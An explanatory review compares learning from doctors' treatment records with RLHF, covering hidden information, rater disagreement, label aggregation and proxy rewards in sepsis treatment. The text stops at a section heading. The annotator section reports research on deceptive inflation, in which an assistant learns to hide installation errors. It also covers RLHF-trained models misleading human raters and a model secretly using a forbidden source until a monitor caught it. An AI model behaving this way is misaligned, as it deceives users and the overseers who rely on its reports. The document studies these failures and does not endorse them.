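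We cannot tell a teacher's aim from a teacher's errors by behaviour alone, so the data fit equally well with another explanation, that the doctors were right and the reason for their choices is missing from the data. Benac and colleagues write that choosing between the two explanations depends on whether a researcher trusts the data collection or the doctors more. Consensus pruning relies on the data collection, and would probably give the patients who got A low scores and delete their records. Checking which patients recovered may not show which explanation is right. As Bovenzi and colleagues point out, hospitals may not assign patients to doctors at random, so a doctor who takes the hardest cases can have the worst results.

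### The smallest addition that would make the doctors right

Benac and colleagues put their faith in the doctors. They ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to have been near-optimal. Their method gives each patient a reward function with two parts:

reward of an action = shared reward + sum over reference points of (closeness × z).

The reference points are combinations of readings spread across the recorded data. Closeness is 1 when the patient's readings match a reference point and falls towards 0 as they move away from it. Each z is a number that raises or lowers the reward of one action near one reference point, for that patient only. The program finds these numbers in two phases:

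1. Set every z to zero and run ordinary IRL. The shared reward then explains as much of the doctors' behaviour as the recorded data allow.
2. Freeze the shared reward and adjust the z values until the doctors' actions look close to optimal, with a penalty for large values. A further penalty stops the program from changing its predictions for the case where every z is zero, so any improvement has to come from the additions.

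In the blood pressure example, phase 1 would put B ahead by 1.1, and phase 2 would raise the reward of A for the patients who received it.

The measure of missing information is the sum of a patient's z values, ignoring minus signs, averaged over all patients. Each z counts once per patient, no matter how many decisions it affects, because a single missing fact, such as an allergy, can shape a whole hospital stay. The closeness weights have a fixed scale because otherwise the program could multiply them by a thousand, divide every z by a thousand, and make the missing information look trivial.

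Benac and colleagues tested the method on a simulated navigation task, a simulation of brain tumour treatment, and real intensive-care records. In the table, "agreement" is the share of the experts' actions that the learned policy matched. For navigation, it covers only the places where the right direction depended on hidden information.

| Task | What the program could see | Agreement, ordinary IRL | Agreement with additions | Size of additions |
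|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator | Month and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour simulator | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
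| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The measure worked as it should in the navigation task. The additions were about as large when one hidden fact decided both turns as they were for a single turn, and they more than doubled when two separate facts decided the turns. In the tumour simulator, where the expert chose each month whether to give chemotherapy, the additions grew as Benac and colleagues hid more features.

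The intensive-care data covered 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors could give a vasopressor, fluids, both or neither. Weakly predictive features barely changed the size of the additions, while the full set cut it by more than half. Some of the remaining additions may reflect bedside information that the database did not contain.

The rise in agreement from 63% to 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. With 30 reference points and four actions, the program has 120 numbers to adjust for each stay, and an average stay contains only about 60 recorded decisions. The program also fits those numbers to the same decisions used to measure agreement. The penalty keeps many of the numbers near zero, but the 89% still isn't directly comparable with the 50–60% of actions that earlier methods matched.

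The method also assumes that the experts were near-optimal. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, or because one of them makes a mistake, phase 2 counts the difference as missing information and the measure comes out too high. If every doctor makes the same mistake, phase 2 finds no inconsistency, so phase 1 builds the mistake into the shared reward and the measure stays low. A large value is therefore a reason to investigate, perhaps by reading the notes of the patients with the largest additions, but a small value does not show that the care was good.

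### When the missing fact also affects the outcome

An unrecorded fact does more damage if it affects the patient's outcome as well as the doctor's choice. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in frail patients and from 10% to 5% in robust ones, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 frail patients and 20 of 100 robust ones. Of the 100 patients who get the drug, 25 die (24 frail and 1 robust). Of the 100 who don't, 16 die (8 of each). If the file does not record frailty, this helpful drug appears to raise the death rate from 16% to 25%.

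An IRL program that learns treatment effects from these records then has to infer a reward that would lead doctors to keep prescribing a drug that seems to kill patients.

A researcher who tests a model's predictions only one step ahead might never notice such errors. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates nine hours of intensive care in which doctors rely partly on unrecorded judgement. A model fitted directly to the data predicted the next step well, but its errors built up quickly over the following hours. A correction that uses recorded variables as indirect evidence about the hidden ones gave consistently smaller errors from the second hour on.

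### Ratings based on part of the story

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal account of this mismatch for annotators. In its model, the AI system has full information about what happened, while the annotator sees only an observation of it, such as a log or a final answer. The annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the expected value under that belief. The Bradley–Terry formula still gives the probability of each choice, but with believed values in place of true rewards.

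Standard RLHF assumes that annotators rate what actually happened. It therefore learns how good things look to them, and trains the model to make things look good.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. To see how the ratings go wrong, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure the user can see −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed.

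- Reporting errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 on average.
- Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0.
- A user who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. An empty log therefore looks worth 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.
- In the user's eyes, hiding errors is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7.

Training on this user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training would favour reporting them only if the user believed the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

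They call this deceptive inflation. Annotators rate the policy higher than they would rate the best policy, and they overestimate its value by more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to stop annotators from underestimating it. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious user assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

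They prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, and the policy that training favours is not the best one (and the best one would not get top ratings), at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

The favoured policy appears to have a higher value than the best policy, but its true value is lower. Its value must therefore be overestimated by more than the best policy's, or underestimated by less, or both.

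The result depends on annotators not knowing what the model tends to do. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would rate it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. Real annotators know far less than that. In one test from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people with three minutes per question accepted 65% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41% before it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model only for its final answers. Its use of a forbidden source rose from 0.9% to 99.9% of questions, then fell to zero when a second model reviewed the full record and training penalised what that model found.

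### Modelling what annotators believe

If a developer knows what annotators believe, the learner can attribute each rating to what the annotator thought happened instead of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. The version that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers considered one of those successes luck.

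The failure came from the error-hiding example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two kinds of success. A reward function that strongly favours success where hiding was arranged can still fit the ratings, and more ratings of the same logs would not rule it out.

Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose describing beliefs by a few features instead. They discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave the hand credit for a grasp when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this false belief would take the credit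 as evidence that people value grasping, and would not reward the robot for putting the hand in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true values if annotators' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If annotators always believe that a grasp and a smooth movement go together, for example, the learner can infer only the combined value of the two from their ratings. The work is theoretical, and the proposal to use large AI models to build models of annotators' beliefs still needs testing.

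### Showing annotators more

A more direct remedy is to show annotators what they were missing. Hospitals can similarly record more, but that helps only with future patients. Developers can give annotators a fuller account of the next batch of outputs, though each rating then takes longer. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing some expensive ratings based on full information with cheaper ones based on less.

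When a model uses tools, annotators can judge each step it takes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of these human judgements, includes a neutral label for exploratory steps that achieve nothing. Adding information about the steps to the final results helped to pick the best of several attempts.

Annotators also can't see the future. A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy, then disappointed when the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated what the user would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and collected ratings only after revealing the outcome. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on the chatbot's claims.

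Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the users and raters during training, then tested the results on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the chatbot about the products.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
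| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. However, it is easy to check whether a screen has 8K resolution, but it would be much harder to simulate the consequences of medical or career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations may need other forms of simulation.

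More information does not always improve a judgement. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that people who choose by the noisy-rational formula can make more errors when they know everything. For example, suppose option A is better than B by 6 points in half of all cases and by 2 points in the rest. With β = 1, someone who knows only the average lead of 4 points picks B by mistake 1.8% of the time. Someone who knows the lead in each case errs 0.2% of the time when it is 6 and 11.9% when it is 2, or about 6% overall. Most of the extra mistakes lose only 2 points, but they suggest that annotators may do better with a well-chosen summary than with thousands of lines of log.

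### When the gap runs the other way

Hospital records sometimes contain information the doctor did not have when choosing a treatment. A laboratory may take two days to grow bacteria from a blood sample, and if the database files the result under the day the sample was taken, a reasonable first choice of antibiotic can look like a mistake. The remedy here is to hide each result from the learner until the time when the doctor could have read it.

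Annotators often have information that the model lacks. Suppose three-quarters of them live in the United States and the rest in Germany, and they compare two answers to a question about which number to call for an ambulance. The Americans choose 911 and the Germans choose 112. A reward model that is given only the text learns that 911 is better by 1.1 points and treats the German choices as mistakes. This is the same problem as in the blood pressure example, with the annotator in the doctor's place, and the hospital remedy applies here too, which means recording where each annotator lives.

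Users, like Liang and colleagues' shoppers, also have wishes that a chatbot cannot see. Emmons and colleagues studied assistants that share a person's goals but have to discover what those goals are. Even such an assistant may have reason to withhold information. For example, it might hide prices to learn which features a shopper likes best. Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. Similarly, when a doctor overrides a computer's recommendation, the hospital could ask for the reason while the doctor still remembers it.

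## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

Two teachers can have the same complete information about a case and still give different answers. A learner that needs one answer per case then has to combine them. Doctors had this problem long before AI developers did, and a standard method for combining annotators' labels began as a way to measure doctors' mistakes.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

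Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each doctor errs when nobody knows the right answer. Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the others graded each patient once, for a total of 315 ratings.

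The method treats a doctor like a diagnostic test that has its own rates of false alarms and missed cases. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for a statistics program, sets out the same model for both. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Guess the true grade of each patient, for example by taking the most common rating.
2. Compare each doctor's ratings with the guesses. This gives an error table for each doctor, showing how often they give each grade to patients whose true grade is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Also count how common each true grade is.
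3. Revise the guesses. For each possible true grade, start with how common it is, then multiply by the probability that each doctor would give the rating they actually gave if that grade were true. Scale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three doctors say whether a patient is fit for surgery, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A doctor who is right 90% of the time says yes, which multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Two doctors who are right 60% of the time say no, and each multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The final odds are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1 in favour of yes, although the majority said no. If only one patient in ten is fit, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the final odds are 4 to 9, so no is now more likely.

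An error table gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 95% of high-risk patients but also 30% of healthy ones. A flag from this doctor multiplies the odds of high risk by only about 3, while no flag divides them by 14. But an error table also requires more estimates. With four grades, each doctor's table has 12 independent numbers, so Dawid and Skene had to estimate 60 of them for five doctors from 315 ratings.

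How much the Dawid–Skene method improves on majority vote depends on the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. When annotators made different mistakes on different kinds of item, it grew to 8.7–10.8 points.

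Simply giving better annotators a bigger vote helped much less (88.1% in the first simulation). The example above suggests why. If votes count in proportion to accuracy, the good doctor has 0.9 votes and the other two have 1.2 between them, so the majority still wins. The Dawid–Skene method in effect weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the doctor is right, which gives the good doctor 2.2 and the other two 0.8 between them, so the good doctor outvotes them.

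The method has no outside check on who is right. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels", because raters score well by agreeing with their peers. The method also has the sign problem described earlier for reward functions, since reversing every true answer and every doctor's reliability fits the data equally well. The Stan manual therefore recommends starting assumptions that favour better-than-chance raters.

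The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker doctors learned the same bad habit at the same hospital, their two votes may provide only as much evidence as one. The odds in the example would then be 6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. When most of the panel shares a habit, the method will mark down the doctors who lack it, as consensus pruning does.

### The same method in preference training

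Huang, Zong and colleagues built the method into the training of chat models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The true answer to each comparison can be that response A is better, that response B is better, or that they tie. The program estimates an error table for each annotator, then discards every comparison it classifies as a tie. It weights the rest by how much the reliable annotators agree. In the version behind the main results, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5, so disputed comparisons still have considerable influence.

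They tested this on two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, with DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method raised the win rate against a reference model from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark. Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, since the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 35.8% without that step. Results for other models and training methods ranged from a gain of 20 percentage points on Arena-Hard to a loss of about one point.

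The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues see this as a success at filtering out ambiguous cases. Some may be ambiguous, but in others the annotators may want different things, and the trained model then learns nothing from those.

The benchmarks cannot show whether raters disagree because of error or different values, because an AI judge picks the winners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the judging instructions used for Arena-Hard in *Diverging Preferences*. The judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons on which people disagreed, and in 73% of those on which they agreed. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model serves people whose preferences differ from the majority's.

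Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has one true preference, though they describe that preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. The assumption has strong effects when there are many raters. Suppose 100 raters are each 60% accurate, and 60 say yes while 40 say no. The odds that yes is correct are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. That near-certainty is right if the raters were judging whether a bone is broken, but if they were judging whether a joke is funny, the method has turned a 60–40 split of opinion into a probability of 99.97%.

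### How to measure agreement

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. Measures of inter-rater reliability therefore allow for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they put most criteria in the same category, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. A version of kappa for three raters divides the agreement above chance (0.15) by the most that was possible (0.35), which gives 0.43. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a two-step gap four times as much as a one-step gap.

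The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated. The rest comes from differences between raters and from leftover noise. By one common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores, because if all the answers are about equally good, there is little real variation to detect.

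Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it can fall below zero. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they differ by two points on every answer, but two scores drawn at random from all the ratings differ by two points only half the time. Observed disagreement is twice what chance predicts, so alpha is about −1. Yet each rater is consistent, and they differ only in how strict they are.

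### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested whether experts give consistent ratings in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four chat models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each answer.

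| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
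| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Every figure for a single psychiatrist is in the "poor" range. Ratings varied most on answers that might reinforce hallucinations (an average distance of 0.60 points from the panel's mean), support suicidal thoughts (0.60) or support self-harm (0.57). They varied least on answers about ADHD (0.46). The difference in variation between the suicide and ADHD answers is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

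The psychiatrists differed consistently. On boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI system, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4. This resembles the example of the two raters who differ only in strictness, and it explains the negative alpha.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different approach. A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and accepted any answer that avoided harm, made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure. B also doubted that a correct rating exists, saying "There's no blood test for a good response." C stressed that users come from many cultures and that the model has no access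 to their circumstances. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer included an explicit reminder that the model was an AI and not a professional.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from clinical philosophies that are each defensible, and that more training or discussion would not remove it. If that is right, the average of A's 4 and C's 2 is a grade that neither of them would give. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging the grades of about eight psychiatrists would raise the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.75. A second panel of that size would then produce much the same averages, but they would still be compromises between incompatible standards.

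The study has several weaknesses. Each philosophy was held by only one psychiatrist, so we can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habit of marking strictly. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. They rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. People asked to explain their ratings afterwards may also describe a more orderly system than the one they used.

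Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high average scores on the two harm scales (above 4.7) as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But they say in describing their method that 5 is the best score on every scale. If so, C thought the answers were safer than the other raters did, and C's ratings look less like a single strict outlook.

Even so, the pattern on boundaries is too regular to be carelessness. A better form could remove some of the disagreement by asking separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it should. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question, and developers could then see that the psychiatrists differ on the second.

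### Do other raters agree more?

Published figures for annotators and doctors vary widely, largely because of what researchers do to the data before measuring agreement.

| Raters and task | Source | Agreement | Labels removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, mental-health answers | Jafari and colleagues | ICC 0.27 | None |
| Physicians, medical answers | Borgohain and Mariathas | Kappa just under 0.4 | None |
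| Annotators, MultiPref preferences | Zhang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.27 | None |
| Annotators, HelpSteer2 preferences | Zhang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.39 | None |
| Annotators, HelpSteer2 helpfulness | *HelpSteer2* | Weighted kappa 0.47, then 0.71 | None at first, then outliers |
| Annotators, HelpSteer3 preferences | Wang and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.89 | Outliers and disputed items |

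The highest figure comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which recruited specialists and collected three to five ratings for each pair of responses. It kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five annotators score a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the published data show near-perfect agreement that the second response is better, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used the same step, among others, to raise kappa from 0.47 to 0.71.

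The physicians' figures come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Since 77% of their judgements were passes, chance agreement is about 65%, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. On this evidence, doctors judging a chatbot agree about as well as ordinary annotators do, but the measures and tasks differ too much to rank the two groups more precisely.

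Doctors also disagree about medicine itself. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies gave the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% in borderline cases. In another, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians on HealthBench did not split into strict and lenient markers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician was judging explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. That share could include differences in philosophy that matter only in certain cases, but it could also include a great deal of random error. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell the two apart.

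### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas did find one fixable cause of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had marked which questions were unclear or lacked necessary information, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or unclear information, 13.4% of those with real medical uncertainty, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. So physicians can agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine can't answer, but they disagree more often when they have to guess what the patient left out. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

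Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree about answers to everyday requests. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined a sample of disputed labels in a dataset of sexist posts and judged 76% of the disagreements to be valid differences of view.

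These studies suggest that most disagreement is not caused by carelessness, though that finding depends on how the researchers interpreted each case. When three members of Zhang's team independently classified the causes of disagreement, their kappa was just under 0.6. Some disagreement also comes from preferences that are hardly moral values, such as a taste for short answers, so treating every disagreement as a clash of values will be wrong nearly as often as treating every one as an error.

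The most direct test for random error is to ask the same person again. In Dawid and Skene's 1979 data, one anaesthetist graded every form three times. Few datasets of chatbot ratings include repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues found enough in two of them to check whether annotators were consistent. In the dataset of harmful requests, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to about a third of the similar pairs they had rated. Age, politics and other traits were poor predictors of inconsistency, so developers cannot solve the problem by screening out a certain type of person.

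Some inconsistency has a reason. One annotator scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Of the 44 inconsistencies they classified, they count 14 as opinions of this kind, which people form on the spot. Such scores are some evidence of what a person cares about, but a learner should not treat either score as settled.

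Consistent annotators may still disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three will give the same ratings when they see the same items again, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values until someone asks what they took "helpful" to mean.

### Choosing what to do with the labels

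The right way to combine labels depends on why they differ.

| Why raters differ | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able raters make random slips | Ask them again | Take a majority vote |
| Some raters are less skilled or lean one way | Test them on cases with known answers | Use Dawid–Skene |
| The case leaves out a fact | Supply the fact and ask again | Repair the case first |
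| Raters read the question differently | Ask what they took it to mean | Reword or split the question |
| Raters have no real preference | Ask them again | Drop or downweight the label |
| Raters have lasting differences in outlook | Ask them again, and ask for reasons | Model each rater or group |
| People's tastes vary | Collect several labels per item | Keep the distribution |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical way to do this sorting. Its model separates item difficulty, annotator bias and momentary noise, and includes a test of whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each person better describes a task.

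Modelling each rater means predicting what A, B or C would say about a new answer, without deciding which of them is right. A developer can then choose whose standard to apply. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical philosophy before they start, and storing it with each of their ratings. The operator of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits a crisis. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because it may be unclear whether the next user is curious or in danger. Modelling each rater also requires many ratings from each person. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had simply rated very few comparisons.

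Keeping a distribution needs less from each person. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict both the average reward for each answer and how much people's opinions of it vary. If everybody scores one answer 3, while half score another 1 and half score it 5, both answers average 3, but opinions vary only on the second. On MultiPref, their model predicted annotators' choices as well as a standard one did (66.4% against 66.3%).

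It was also better at spotting disputed comparisons. Given one disputed and one agreed comparison, it would rank the disputed one as more divisive 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. That is far from reliable, but developers could still use such a model to find requests where the chatbot should ask what the user wants, or to send the most disputed answers to a person for review, as Jafari and colleagues suggest for suicide and psychosis.

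*The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises majority voting for silencing minorities, and one of the remedies it lists is a "soft" form of Dawid–Skene, which keeps the final probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. These probabilities represent doubt about which answer is true, not the range of opinions among raters. In the example of 100 raters, the soft label would be 99.97% yes, even though 40 of them said no.

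None of these methods can recover disagreement that nobody recorded. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets either had one annotator per item or merged several labels into one. Replacing annotators with AI models could lose even more disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the way human annotators split on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. On the most disputed items, models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer beat comparable chat models in only 18% of tests.

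Whether dissent counts as error also depends on what the developer hired the annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement from those who supply evidence and those who have authority of their own. OpenAI used annotators in the first way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. For that purpose, an annotator with different values is giving wrong answers. If annotators are supposed to speak for users, or doctors for patients, the same screening removes some of the people whose views the developer needs.

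Hospital records are also hard to learn from because each patient usually gets one course of treatment. The records don't show what a second doctor would have decided about the same patient at the same moment, or whether the first doctor would make the same decision again. A learner can only compare patients whose records look similar, so it may confuse differences between doctors with differences between patients. Researchers could avoid this problem as the 1979 study did, by giving several doctors the same written cases and showing each doctor some cases twice.

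## What goes wrong when a measurable stand-in replaces the real goal?

A program can learn the wrong thing even from skilled teachers who agree with one another, because the number it trains on may not measure the real goal. Hospitals seldom record the result that matters most, such as how well a patient is living a year after going home, so researchers use a measurable substitute, called a proxy outcome. In RLHF, the proxy is the annotator's approval.

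A proxy that closely tracked the real goal in past data may fail when a program tries to maximise it, because there is usually some way to raise the proxy without achieving the goal.

### Why sepsis programs don't wait for survival

Programs that learn to treat sepsis usually choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every hour or every four hours. The aim is to keep the patient alive, but researchers don't know whether that worked until the end of the stay. A three-day record in four-hour steps contains 18 decisions and one outcome, so the program has to estimate which decisions contributed to that outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) add in *medR* that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

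For this reason, many researchers also reward the program at intermediate steps. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used the estimated log-odds of dying in hospital as a penalty at every step, as the researchers' clinical colleagues advised. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) rewarded any fall in the estimated log-odds of death within 30 days. For example, if the estimated risk drops from 20% to 10%, the odds drop from 1/4 to 1/9 and the reward is ln(9/4), or 0.81.

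The risk estimate comes from a model that has learned which readings tend to accompany death under ordinary care. A drug that makes a reading look normal can therefore lower the estimated risk even if it doesn't treat the illness.

The other common proxy is a severity score called SOFA, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA on the grounds that this suits step-by-step treatment better than a final outcome alone. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) combines SOFA with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen:

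reward for one step = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The reward function also subtracts 0.025 if SOFA stays at the same value above zero, and it gives a final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1 so that lactate cannot outweigh survival.

Under these weights, the program gains 1.52 points when lactate falls by 1 unit, about as much as it would gain if SOFA fell by 12, or half the scale. The cap on the lactate term also creates a loophole. If lactate jumps by 2 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next two, the program loses 1.93 points for the jump and gains 3.05 for the two falls. The patient's lactate is back where it started, but the program is about 1 point ahead, even after the penalties for an unchanged SOFA. A doctor would struggle to produce that pattern on purpose, so the loophole may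 be harmless in practice, but it is hard to spot from the formula.

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, warn that short-term indicators may not correlate with survival. They searched the records of 14,012 patients for the measurements that best predicted death, which were blood oxygen and clotting time, and added both to the reward. This ties the reward more closely to survival in past data. But a measurement can predict death without causing it, in which case correcting the measurement does not in itself prevent death.

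### How the reward changes the treatment

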